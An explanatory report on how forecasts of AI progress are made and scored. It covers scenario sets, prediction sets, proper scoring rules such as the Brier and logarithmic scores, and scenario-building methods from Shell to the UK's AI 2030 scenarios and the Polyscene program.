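# Scenario sets and prediction sets as forecasts of AI development: how to elicit and score them

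## Kinds of forecast and the basic rules for scoring them

A forecast of AI development is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, or what will follow. Some forecasters give a single year or number. Others spread probability over every possible outcome, which is the fullest answer an uncertain person can give. Partial answers fall between these two, such as a range of dates, a list of outcomes that probably contains the right one, a ranking, or a few stories about 2030. Governments and research groups publish partial forecasts, and it is often unclear what would make one wrong. The central question about partial forecasts is what forecasters and their readers gain and lose by giving less than a full probability distribution.

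### One question, six answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, made by a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters whom the Institute surveys every month. The Institute defined AGI roughly as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

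Suppose one person held all those beliefs, which is a simplification because the medians come from separate answers. A quarter of 80% is 20%, so this person gives a 20% chance to each of five cases: AGI by 2039, between 2039 and 2050, between 2050 and 2065, between 2065 and 2100, and not before 2100.

The *point forecast* is 2050, which is easy to misread. It is the person's median conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the person gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the median falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. A point forecast also leaves out the spread. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software task an AI could complete with 80% success would be one that takes a human 3.4 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, the AI evaluator METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. We can't tell from the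 3.4-hour forecast alone whether that result was a shock or well within what the experts thought possible.

A *full distribution* puts a probability on every year and on "not before 2100". A reader can work out the median, a range or a ranking from it, but cannot reconstruct the distribution from any of those. The forecaster has to give judgments they may not really have, such as how much likelier 2071 is than 2072.

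An *interval forecast* gives two endpoints and the probability that the outcome falls between them, here 40% for 2039 to 2065. It shows some of the uncertainty but not how the probability is distributed. Two people could give this same forecast even if one puts most of the remaining 60% on AGI arriving before 2039 and the other puts most of it on AGI never arriving.

A *prediction set* is more general than an interval because it can include separate ranges. For example, a forecast might assign a 60% probability to the set "between 2039 and 2065, or not before 2100". The forecast does not show which outcomes in the set are more likely.

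A *ranked list* orders the cases by probability but omits the probabilities themselves. With the years cut at 2039, 2065 and 2100, the middle period ranks first and the other three cases tie behind it. But this order depends heavily on where the years are cut. If the middle period is split at 2050, all five cases have 20% and tie.

The last form is the *narrative scenario set*, a few descriptions of how the future might unfold. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five, grouped by whether the advance of AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. In "Slow Burn", progress slows, limited adoption brings little economic benefit, job losses stay concentrated in certain sectors, and security measures contain most harms. Narrative scenarios describe which developments go together and why, which the other five forms do not. But the scenarios need not come with probabilities,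 they can overlap, and the real future may resemble none of them.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Scoring is easier to follow with fewer outcomes. In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities describe three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews at the level of a good PhD student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced human eight hours. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help.
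- **Moderate progress.** AI is an effective collaborator that handles almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and drafts novels that a mainstream publisher could release after ordinary editing. Robo-taxis can go anywhere a human driver can, and robots load the dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people do.
- **Rapid progress.** AI can surpass the best human minds: no freelance software engineer outperforms it, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days. Robots can do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people.

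The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human, whether or not anyone has adopted it. On average, the 69 economists in the study gave slow progress 39%, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. Their answers varied considerably, with the middle half ranging from 31.5% to 64.5% for the moderate scenario. The questionnaire told respondents that experts in an earlier survey had expected about 48% of a panel to choose "moderate", which may partly explain why the economists' average was so close to that figure.

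Probabilities that add up to 100% need a *partition*, a division of all possible outcomes into cases of which exactly one must occur. Three scenarios don't form a partition by themselves. For example, software might advance quickly while robotics stalls, so that the world partly matches two scenarios but fully matches none. Karger and colleagues solved this problem by asking which scenario a panel of experts will most often choose as the best match at the end of 2030. The procedure used to determine afterwards which outcome occurred is called the *resolution*. Here it always yields one of the three scenarios, unless there is a tie.

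### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A forecaster could use the economists' averages to issue the prediction set "slow or moderate" at 86%. The panel's decision in 2030 will settle whether that set contains the outcome, but showing that 86% was the right number takes a track record, not a single result. *Coverage* is the share of a forecaster's prediction sets that contain the true outcome. About 86 of every hundred sets issued at 86% should contain it.

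*Calibration* extends the idea to probabilities in general. About 14% of the events to which a forecaster gave a 14% probability should happen. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines calibration as the statistical consistency between forecasts and observations. *Sharpness* is how narrow or concentrated the forecasts are, and it depends only on the forecasts. A forecaster should make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

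A forecast can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. The set "slow, moderate or rapid" always contains the outcome because it excludes nothing. A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues gives a less trivial example. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a random number, then drew an outcome from a bell curve centered on that number with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the number and forecast exactly that curve. Another knew only how outcomes vary in the long run and issued the same wide curve every time. Both passed the standard check of calibration, but 90% intervals from the first forecaster's curves are about 3.3 units wide and those from the second's about 4.7, so a user would prefer the first. We still need a single number that accounts for both calibration and narrowness.

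### Scores that make honesty the best policy

The U.S. Weather Bureau's Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, supplied one. Give the scenario that occurs the value 1 and the others 0, subtract these values from the stated probabilities, square the differences and add them up:

Brier penalty = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

Here p is the stated probability of each scenario and o is its 1 or 0. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The *logarithmic score*, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, uses only the probability of the scenario that occurred:

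Logarithmic penalty = −ln p(what occurred)

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. Both are also *strictly* proper, which means that any other report does worse in expectation. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition, in 1956. It treats scores as penalties, as this report does, while some older work treats them as rewards.

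We can compare four reports that a forecaster who believes the economists' averages might submit. Each report's expected penalty is its average penalty across the three outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's beliefs (39%, 47%, 14%), whatever probabilities the report gives.

| Report (slow, moderate, rapid) | Brier penalty if slow / moderate / rapid | Expected Brier | Log penalty if slow / moderate / rapid | Expected log |
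|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 39, 47, 14 | 0.61 / 0.45 / 1.11 | 0.607 | 0.94 / 0.76 / 1.97 | 0.997 |
| Exaggerated: 25, 70, 5 | 1.06 / 0.16 / 1.46 | 0.688 | 1.39 / 0.36 / 3.00 | 1.128 |
| Equal thirds | 0.67 / 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.667 | 1.10 / 1.10 / 1.10 | 1.099 |
| Rapid nearly ruled out: 45, 54, 1 | 0.59 / 0.41 / 1.47 | 0.633 | 0.80 / 0.62 / 4.61 | 1.246 |

The honest report has the lowest expected penalty in both columns. A forecaster who exaggerates the favorite from 47% to 70% should expect a larger penalty than if they had given each scenario a probability of one third.

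Under the Brier score, the expected penalty equals an amount that depends only on the forecaster's beliefs, plus the sum of the squared gaps between the reported and believed probabilities. Only an honest report makes that sum zero, so an honest report has the lowest expected penalty. For the exaggerated report, the gaps are 0.14, 0.23 and 0.09. Their squares add up to 0.081, which raises the expected penalty from 0.607 to 0.688.

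This holds only in expectation. If moderate progress does occur, the exaggerator's penalty is 0.16 and the honest forecaster's is 0.45. The forecaster believes that outcome has a 47% chance, so one resolved question is weak evidence of who forecast well. Honest forecasts get better scores on average over many questions, but a question about 2030 resolves only once.

Plausible-looking scores can fail the test. One example is the "linear" score, which is the probability the forecaster placed on the outcome that occurred. Under this score, the honest report has an expected score of 0.393, the exaggerated one 0.434, and a report that moderate progress is certain 0.47. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the linear score is improper and encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of whatever they think most likely. They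 also discuss the zero-one score, which is 1 if the forecaster's top choice occurs and 0 otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper, because 47% on moderate and 99% on moderate receive the same score. A forecaster therefore has no incentive to misreport, but also none to report probabilities accurately.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores still matters. In the table, the report that nearly rules out rapid progress does better than equal thirds on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic one, where the penalty for putting 1% on something that then happens is very large (and the penalty for 0% is infinite). Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever runs the contest has to decide which mistakes matter. Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus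 uses the logarithmic one. The logarithmic score is also the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what occurred. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) counts this as an advantage, but that is debatable for scenarios. If rapid progress occurs, a forecaster who favored moderate progress was arguably closer than one who favored slow progress, and neither score gives credit for that.

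The *continuous ranked probability score* can be used for forecasts of dates and quantities. It treats a forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "by 2030?" and "by 2031?", and adds up the Brier scores, (p − o)², for each threshold, with ever finer steps between thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery point out that for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so single numbers and full distributions can be scored on the same scale.

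### Asking for less than a distribution

When forecasters report only a summary of their beliefs, the score has to fit that summary. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated three people predicting a volatile asset price. A statistician, who knew how the price was generated but had not been told which summary the score required, always gave the true mean. An optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist won on relative error.

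A feature of a distribution is *elicitable* if there is a score under which forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting that feature honestly. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. Suppose someone thinks the longest software task AI can complete next year is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 20 hours. The mean is 9 and the median is 4. Under squared error, the expected penalty is 60.7 for reporting 9 and 85.7 for reporting 4. Under absolute error, it is 7.3 for reporting 9 and 5.7 for reporting 4. AI forecasts are often skewed like this one, and a forecaster asked for a "best guess" without being told the score has to choose between the mean and the median.

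Some features, such as the variance, a common measure of spread, are not elicitable. Someone certain of 3 hours and someone certain of 20 should both report a variance of zero. If zero is the best report under each belief, it must also be the best under a fifty-fifty mixture of the two, because the expected penalty under the mixture is the average of the expected penalties under the two beliefs. But the variance of that mixture is about 72, so no score can reward the honest answer in all three cases. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that some kinds of interval are not elicitable either, while others, including the equal-tailed interval, are.

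## How planners build a set of scenarios

The economists who put probabilities on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress used scenarios that other people had written. Scenario planners write scenarios for companies and governments, but they mostly don't regard this as forecasting, and their rules differ from the ones a forecaster would choose.

### Shell and the five criteria

In 1967 the American strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as an imagined chain of events, written to show what causes what and where someone must make a decision. By that definition, "AGI by 2039" is an outcome rather than a scenario, because it doesn't describe the events that lead to AGI.

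The best-known early use was at the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack and his fellow planners wrote a set of scenarios in the early 1970s. These ranged from oil-producing states restricting supply to growth continuing without a crisis. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that kind when the oil embargo began in October 1973. The scenarios helped Shell prepare, though the story is often told as one of successful prediction. Because the set included both a supply crisis and no crisis, it would have contained something close to the truth either way.

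Abdelwahed and colleagues list five criteria that planners apply. A scenario should be *plausible*, meaning that it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It should be *internally consistent*, with no parts that contradict one another. It should be *relevant* to the decision and *challenging* to the organization's expectations. The scenarios should also be *different from one another* in structure, rather than variations on one base case.

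None of these criteria requires the set to contain what actually happens. If an organization's expectations are sensible, the requirement to challenge them may lead its planners to leave out the most probable future.

### Two axes, pair tests and balances

In the simplest method, a small group lists the forces that could shape the future, picks the two that seem most important and uncertain, and imagines two extremes for each. Crossing them gives four combinations, and the group writes a story for each one worth exploring. Abdelwahed and colleagues give a simplified version of the Shell exercise, in which the two forces are whether the oil producers' cartel holds together and whether the Middle East goes to war. If there is war and the cartel holds, the United States resupplies Israel and the producers respond with an embargo. If there is peace and the cartel splits, growth continues. The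 exercise leaves the other two combinations unexplored, including a united cartel in a peaceful region, which was roughly the conventional projection of the time.

Using two axes keeps a workshop manageable, but every other uncertainty has to become a detail in one of the four stories. *General morphological analysis* allows more factors. Analysts list several factors, give each a few possible states, and consider every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, so analysts check which pairs of states can't occur together and discard every combination that contains such a pair. Six factors with five states each have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs to check.

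We can try this with three factors from the UK Government's 2026 scenarios: whether AI progress slows or continues, whether adoption is low or high, and whether AI displaces few workers or many. These give eight combinations. The government treats higher adoption as a requirement for significant displacement, which rules out pairing low adoption with high displacement and leaves six combinations. But it also notes that uneven adoption could be enough, so another analyst might reasonably have kept the pair.

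A pair test only rules out combinations. *Cross-impact balances*, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, also accounts for how strongly the factors influence one another. Analysts score each influence, typically from −3 to +3. For each combination, they add up the scores for the influences on each factor, and they keep the combination only if every factor is in the state that its total favors. The scores below are invented, although most of their signs follow the government's notes. The −1 represents a public backlash against job losses.

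| If this is so | Push towards high adoption | Push towards high displacement |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | −2 | −2 |
| AI progress continues | +2 | +2 |
| Adoption is low | | −3 |
| Adoption is high | | +1 |
| Displacement is low | 0 | |
| Displacement is high | −1 | |

Suppose that progress continues and that adoption and displacement are both high. The total push on adoption is +2 − 1 = +1, and on displacement +2 + 1 = +3. Both totals favor the high state, so the combination is consistent. The only other consistent combination is that progress slows and adoption and displacement are both low.

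This test is much stricter than the pair test, and it would remove one of the government's scenarios. In "Augmented Growth", progress continues and adoption is high, yet displacement stays low, even though the total push of +3 favors higher displacement. The government attributes the low displacement to shortages of computing power and to social, legal and practical reasons for keeping humans involved in most tasks. If we add those reasons to the table as a factor with a push of −4, the total falls to −1 and the scenario becomes consistent. A combination may therefore fail the test because it is impossible or because the analysts left something out of the table.

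### The UK's five scenarios

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how the UK Government Office for Science combined workshops with morphological analysis to build its first AI scenarios in 2023. The team listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. For each group, it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, these were gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human oversight, and an early AGI that improves itself and can set its own goals.

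The team acknowledged that giving each uncertainty only two extreme outcomes was unrealistic, but this kept the number of combinations down to 32. It then tested each outcome against every other and removed 19 combinations as particularly implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining 13, though not on which were most likely, and the vote helped the team choose a final five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The team consulted more than 70 experts over the whole project.

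The office had already decided to leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials could test policies against the scenarios. It had also deliberately left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts it spoke to thought that good outcomes would require policy. Both choices make sense for testing policy, but they leave a forecaster with no scenario in which the government acts and things go well.

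The update of June 2026 has six uncertainties, because the office separated job displacement from adoption. It also replaced the pairs of extremes with scales from 1 to 5. The ends of each scale mark the office's view of the plausible range for 2030, so a 1 on capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. The office rewrote the scenarios using new research, workshops and peer review, but its account of the update reports no second round of elimination or voting. These are the scores in the scenario narratives:

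| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are judgments, and some are loose. Slow Burn's access score is 2 in the office's own list of changes since 2023 but 3 in the narrative. Some scenarios also changed a lot between editions. The closest 2023 counterpart to Open Frontier, "AI Wild West", had a capability score of 3, and the closest counterpart to Take-Off had a safety score of 4. Readers can't tell how the government's view of the future has changed just by matching the old scenarios to the new ones.

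An annex describes the three capability trajectories separately. In the first, progress slows. AI writes nearly all code and completes some tasks that would take an experienced person days, but skilled humans remain better at open-ended work. In the second, progress continues, and AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could perform, including some that take a month or longer. In the third, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Slow Burn and Open Frontier follow the first trajectory, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy follow the second, and only Take-Off follows the third.

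The table makes it easy to find futures that the set leaves out. Every scenario that scores 3 or more on capability scores at least 4 on adoption. The office generally assumed that more capable AI would see more use, but it concedes that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is restricted or if legal and cultural barriers hold. No scenario covers that case. The set also has no scenario that scores 2 or 4 on capability.

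The five scenarios also overlap, so they are not a partition. For example, progress could slow and few people could lose their jobs, while *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with the best closed ones. That world would match Open Frontier on access and Slow Burn on displacement. The office expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, or to start in one and move into another.

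### Nine yes-or-no questions and a scale of progress

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, applied a similar method to more combinations in *The future of AI*. It presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The Centre introduces the scenarios with two axes, fast or gradual progress and centralized or decentralized development, but it built them from nine factors. Two axes give only four combinations, which is too few to separate five scenarios.

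The Centre for Future Generations says it began with 25 factors that could change important decisions, then looked for ones that were as independent of one another as possible and in the middle of the causal chain. It excluded a public backlash as too far upstream and job losses as too far downstream, since job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The UK office, by contrast, had treated job displacement as a separate uncertainty. The two teams could therefore agree about how AI affects work and still build scenario sets that look quite different.

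The Centre turned its nine remaining factors into yes-or-no questions, many of them with measurable thresholds. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. A "powerful open-weight model" is one trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Such answers are much easier to check in 2030 than a score of 3 for global cooperation.

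Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 combinations of answers. The team examined pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rule excluded an escalating US–China race without automated AI research, because the team thought governments would not treat AI as such a security priority without the gains from automation. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It is debatable, because governments might launch huge projects in anticipation of automated research.

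Another rule depends on a term that the Centre defines in two contradictory ways. The rule excludes futures that combine a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of every competitor, with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. The Centre defines a narrow lead as less than a year in its list of factors, so an American front-runner could not meet both conditions. It defines a narrow lead as at least a year in its explanation of the rule, which makes the two conditions compatible.

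The Centre left out any future in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more for policy and the team wanted fewer scenarios, "not because it is unlikely". This is a reasonable way to design an exercise for officials, but it means that a future's absence from the set is not evidence that the Centre thought it improbable.

The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year, and sent the drafts to a panel. By the Centre's count, the panel had 20 experts from academia, civil society and government. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to industry. By contrast, the reviewers and advisers for the UK update included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The team asked the panel whether the scenarios were plausible, what was missing, and whether the important actors behaved believably. It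 asked specialists narrower questions on topics such as biological weapons or AI development in China. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. After the feedback, it added a second ending with lasting rivalry but no direct war. It also considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios and decided against it.

Some of the ten endings share the same story for years before they diverge. In Plateau, the two endings are identical until 2027, when a fictional company called FrontierAI finishes an enormous training run. In one ending the result disappoints and investment collapses, while in the other the run succeeds and rivals soon copy it. A branch like this makes the two endings clearly distinct, but readers can't use earlier events to predict which one will happen.

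The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a set with a simpler structure in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios that run from stalled to accelerated progress, based on expert insights and a trial version of the OECD's AI Capability Indicators. Because all four are arranged by the pace of progress, their range would be easier to divide into cases that don't overlap than the UK's six scales would be, but a single scale has no obvious place for uneven progress.

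All three sets include a future in which progress stalls or slows and one in which it accelerates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sets had been produced independently, because some of the same people worked on more than one of them. Hobbs and Docherty both contributed to the Centre's scenarios, and Hobbs also advised on the UK update. The Centre also cites the UK's 2023 exercise as support for its choice of method.

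### Polyscene: letting a computer write the set

Workshop participants have time to explore only some combinations, and they may favor futures that feel familiar. Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene, a program published in October 2026, to search for scenarios automatically. An analyst first describes in a formal language which facts can change, which actions are possible and under what conditions, and what each actor wants. The analyst also names the *drivers*, the facts whose final values distinguish one scenario from another. A script then sets the starting conditions from news and other data. The program searches the chains of events up to a chosen length and returns one story for each combination of final driver values that it can reach.

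The five criteria become rules that the program can check:

- **Plausible.** Every action must serve the interests of the actor who takes it, prepare for something that does, or respond to another actor, and the events must connect causally.
- **Consistent.** Facts that the analyst has declared incompatible never hold together.
- **Relevant.** Something that the organization cares about must end up changed.
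- **Challenging.** The drivers must not all end where the organization expects them to.
- **Different.** No two scenarios may end with the same values for the drivers.

The first test covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from conditions on January 1, 2021. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. With at most five events per story, the program returned eight scenarios, in which a total of five pairs went to war. Three of those pairs had fought by January 1, 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran–Ukraine and Russia–United States, had not, and neither had any of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario.

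Random selection is too easy a comparison for this result. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three wars, but the starting data already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, including the three that went to war. The search removed only two of the seven, Russia–Israel and China–United States. The researchers also built the model after the events and counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. They present the result as an illustration, not a standalone test.

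The program did less well on which wars would happen at the same time. All three were under way in June 2025, but none of the eight scenarios includes all three, or even pairs the war in Ukraine with another war. With seven events per story, the set grows to 11 scenarios and includes the war in Ukraine together with the one between Iran and the United States.

The second test concerned manufacturers and a refiner that depended on the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore or the Strait of Hormuz. The drivers were whether the route was closed, whether shipping lines had diverted, and whether the company had stopped production. Each route's set contained three of the eight possible outcomes. The researchers excluded the March 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal by the container ship *Ever Given* because they had used it to tune the model. Of the remaining 11 outcomes, three occurred: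 the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, the closure of Baltimore after a bridge collapse in March 2024, and a partial diversion from the Panama Canal in 2024.

The program missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars and others paused European plants because parts were late. It missed them because the limit was five events, and a stoppage in the model requires six: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock.

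Some of the successful scenarios predicted the outcome but not the events that led to it. In the Panama scenario, an accident blocks the canal and ships sail around South America. In reality, a drought reduced traffic, and the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail, an option the model did not include. The scenario came true if we judge only by the final state, but it got the causes wrong, and Kahn and Wiener's definition of a scenario includes causes.

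Polyscene's outcomes can't overlap at any one moment, because each has different values for the drivers. But several can occur in turn over a period of years, as three did at the Suez Canal between 2021 and 2024. The sets aren't exhaustive either. None of the three scenarios for the Strait of Hormuz had happened by January 2026. The route had stayed open, as the model's conventional outcome assumed, but the program couldn't include that future because its scenarios had to be challenging.

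## Deciding which scenario came true

A scenario has many parts, so a judge has to decide how many of them must come true. For example, the verdict on Polyscene's Panama Canal scenario depends on whether the judge counts its causes or only its final state. Forecasts of a date or a number leave less room for such disputes.

### The cost of each added detail

The strictest rule accepts a scenario only if every detail in it happens. The probability of that is a product:

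P(whole story) = P(detail 1) × P(detail 2, given detail 1) × P(detail 3, given details 1 and 2) × …

A scenario's probability is the product of the probabilities of its details, each given the earlier ones, so adding a detail can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If each detail is 90% likely given the earlier ones, a scenario with ten details has a 35% chance of coming true, and one with twenty has a 12% chance. The probability falls less when the details make each other more likely. If each is 99% likely given the earlier ones, a scenario with ten details has a 90% chance. But even a perfectly consistent scenario is no more likely than its least likely detail.

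The slow-progress scenario for 2030 contains more than a dozen claims. One is that AI can produce a three-minute song that listeners who don't know its origin would rate as highly as a major label's release. Under the strict rule, the scenario would not count as having come true if only this claim were false.

Suppose there is a 47% chance that AI progress is broadly moderate, and that the moderate scenario adds ten details like those above. The chance that this scenario comes true exactly as written is 0.47 × 0.35, or 16%. If the slow and rapid scenarios each add ten similar details, there is a 35% chance that one of the three comes true exactly and a 65% chance that none does.

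If a scenario has ten details and each has a 90% chance however the others turn out, there is a 35% chance that all ten happen and a 93% chance that at least eight do. A probability for the scenario therefore means little until the forecaster knows how many details must happen for it to count as true.

### Thresholds with a "none of these" case

One fix is to replace each scenario's story with measurements. All three AI-progress scenarios describe freelance software work and household robots, so we can write tests for both. We have to turn phrases such as "almost all jobs" and "some modern homes" into numbers, and the cut-offs below are only one possible choice.

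| Test | Software | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI completes at least 50% of jobs that take an experienced human eight hours | A robot can load a dishwasher in at least 10% of modern homes, with occasional help |
| Moderate | AI completes at least 90% of jobs that take up to five days | A robot can do this in at least 95% of American homes, unaided and as fast as most people |
| Rapid | In blind comparisons, clients prefer a human's work on fewer than 5% of jobs | A robot can do this in at least 95% of homes worldwide, and can fix the plumbing |

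The result in each column is the highest test that AI passes, or "below slow" if it passes none. Each column has four possible results, so there are 16 combinations. A scenario comes true if it is the result in both columns. The other 13 combinations, including "below slow" in both columns, count as "none of these". Exactly one of the four outcomes, the three scenarios and "none of these", therefore applies.

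Its weakness is that "none of these" covers so many outcomes. It would be the answer if AI passed the rapid test in software but only the slow test in robotics, and a forecaster might well think some mismatch of this kind more likely than not. Dropping robotics would shrink the "none" case to a stall in software, but then the rapid scenario could come true in a world where no robot can load a dishwasher. Adding more measurements makes the problem worse, because five columns would have 1,024 combinations and only three of them would match a scenario.

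Someone also has to take the measurements in 2030. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median skilled forecaster expected it in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. This question should be easy to settle if METR keeps publishing, but METR's tasks are not a random sample of freelance jobs. AI could reach 80% success on METR's eight-hour tasks well before or after it can do half of the eight-hour jobs that clients post.

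### Checklists and nearest matches

A checklist lets the judge choose a scenario even if none matches completely. The judge lists indicators for each scenario, counts how many have occurred, and picks the scenario with the most. If the scenarios describe AI capabilities, rapid progress would also produce most of the achievements on the slow scenario's list. For example, an AI that can write a prize-winning novel can also write a respectable short story. The slow scenario's list therefore needs to include the limits that mainly distinguish it, such as AI-written novels that still need heavy rewriting and cars that cannot drive themselves everywhere.

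A judge using a checklist also has to decide how much each item counts. Karger and colleagues describe their scenarios across five domains: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI has reached the rapid level in research, problem-solving and agency, but only the slow level in creativity and robotics. With one item per domain, the rapid scenario leads three to two. If the judge splits robotics into two items, cars and household robots, the scenarios tie at three each.

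Another option is to pick the nearest scenario, which gives partial credit for near misses. We can number the levels (1 for slow, 2 for moderate, 3 for rapid) and measure how far the imagined world is from each scenario.

| Domain | Level in 2030 | Gap from slow | Gap from moderate | Gap from rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Problem-solving | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agency | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
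| Creativity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Robotics | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Sum of gaps** | | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| **Sum of squared gaps** | | 12 | **5** | 8 |

Rapid is the nearest scenario if we add up the gaps. If we square them first, which penalizes large misses more heavily, moderate is nearest, even though no domain is at the moderate level. If robotics counts double, all three scenarios tie at 6 without squaring. A nearest-scenario rule almost always gives an answer, but in mixed worlds that answer can depend on choices with no obvious justification. It also gives an answer when every scenario is badly wrong, unless the judge sets a maximum distance beyond which no scenario counts.

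### A vote of experts

A panel can vote on which scenario came true, with each member weighing the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute chose this method for the first wave of its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in the summer of 2025. Respondents read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each one when asked in December 2030 which best matches the general level of AI progress to date (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Institute will put that question to the same panel or a similar one. The planned mix is 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists.

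The instructions were to make an overall judgment, allowing that progress might be slow in some capabilities and fast in others. A vote can therefore classify the mixed world in the table above without a formula. However, panels may weigh the domains differently, and the result may depend on who is still on the panel in 2030. Many of the judges may also have made forecasts in 2025 and could be inclined to see the world they predicted.

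Experts can disagree about the facts too. Connacher Murphy, the white paper's first author, mentioned in an online discussion that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, a view another participant found crazy. If readers can't agree on whether a description fits the present, a vote in 2030 may partly measure how voters read the description.

### From vote shares to probabilities

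On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid and 28% would choose slow, which leaves about 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues at first reported these figures as probabilities, writing in their November 2025 white paper that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". The Institute's online announcement also presented the figures as probabilities and left out the words "best matching".

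Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to both changes. A scenario can be the best match of three without being a good description of the world, so leaving out "best matching" overstates what the respondents believed. A share of votes is also not a probability, since an election model that expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote does not give him a 55% chance of winning.

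Murphy soon agreed to restore "best matching", but he defended presenting the results as probabilities. The Institute changed the probability wording by December 2, after another critic, who writes as titotal, also objected to it. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

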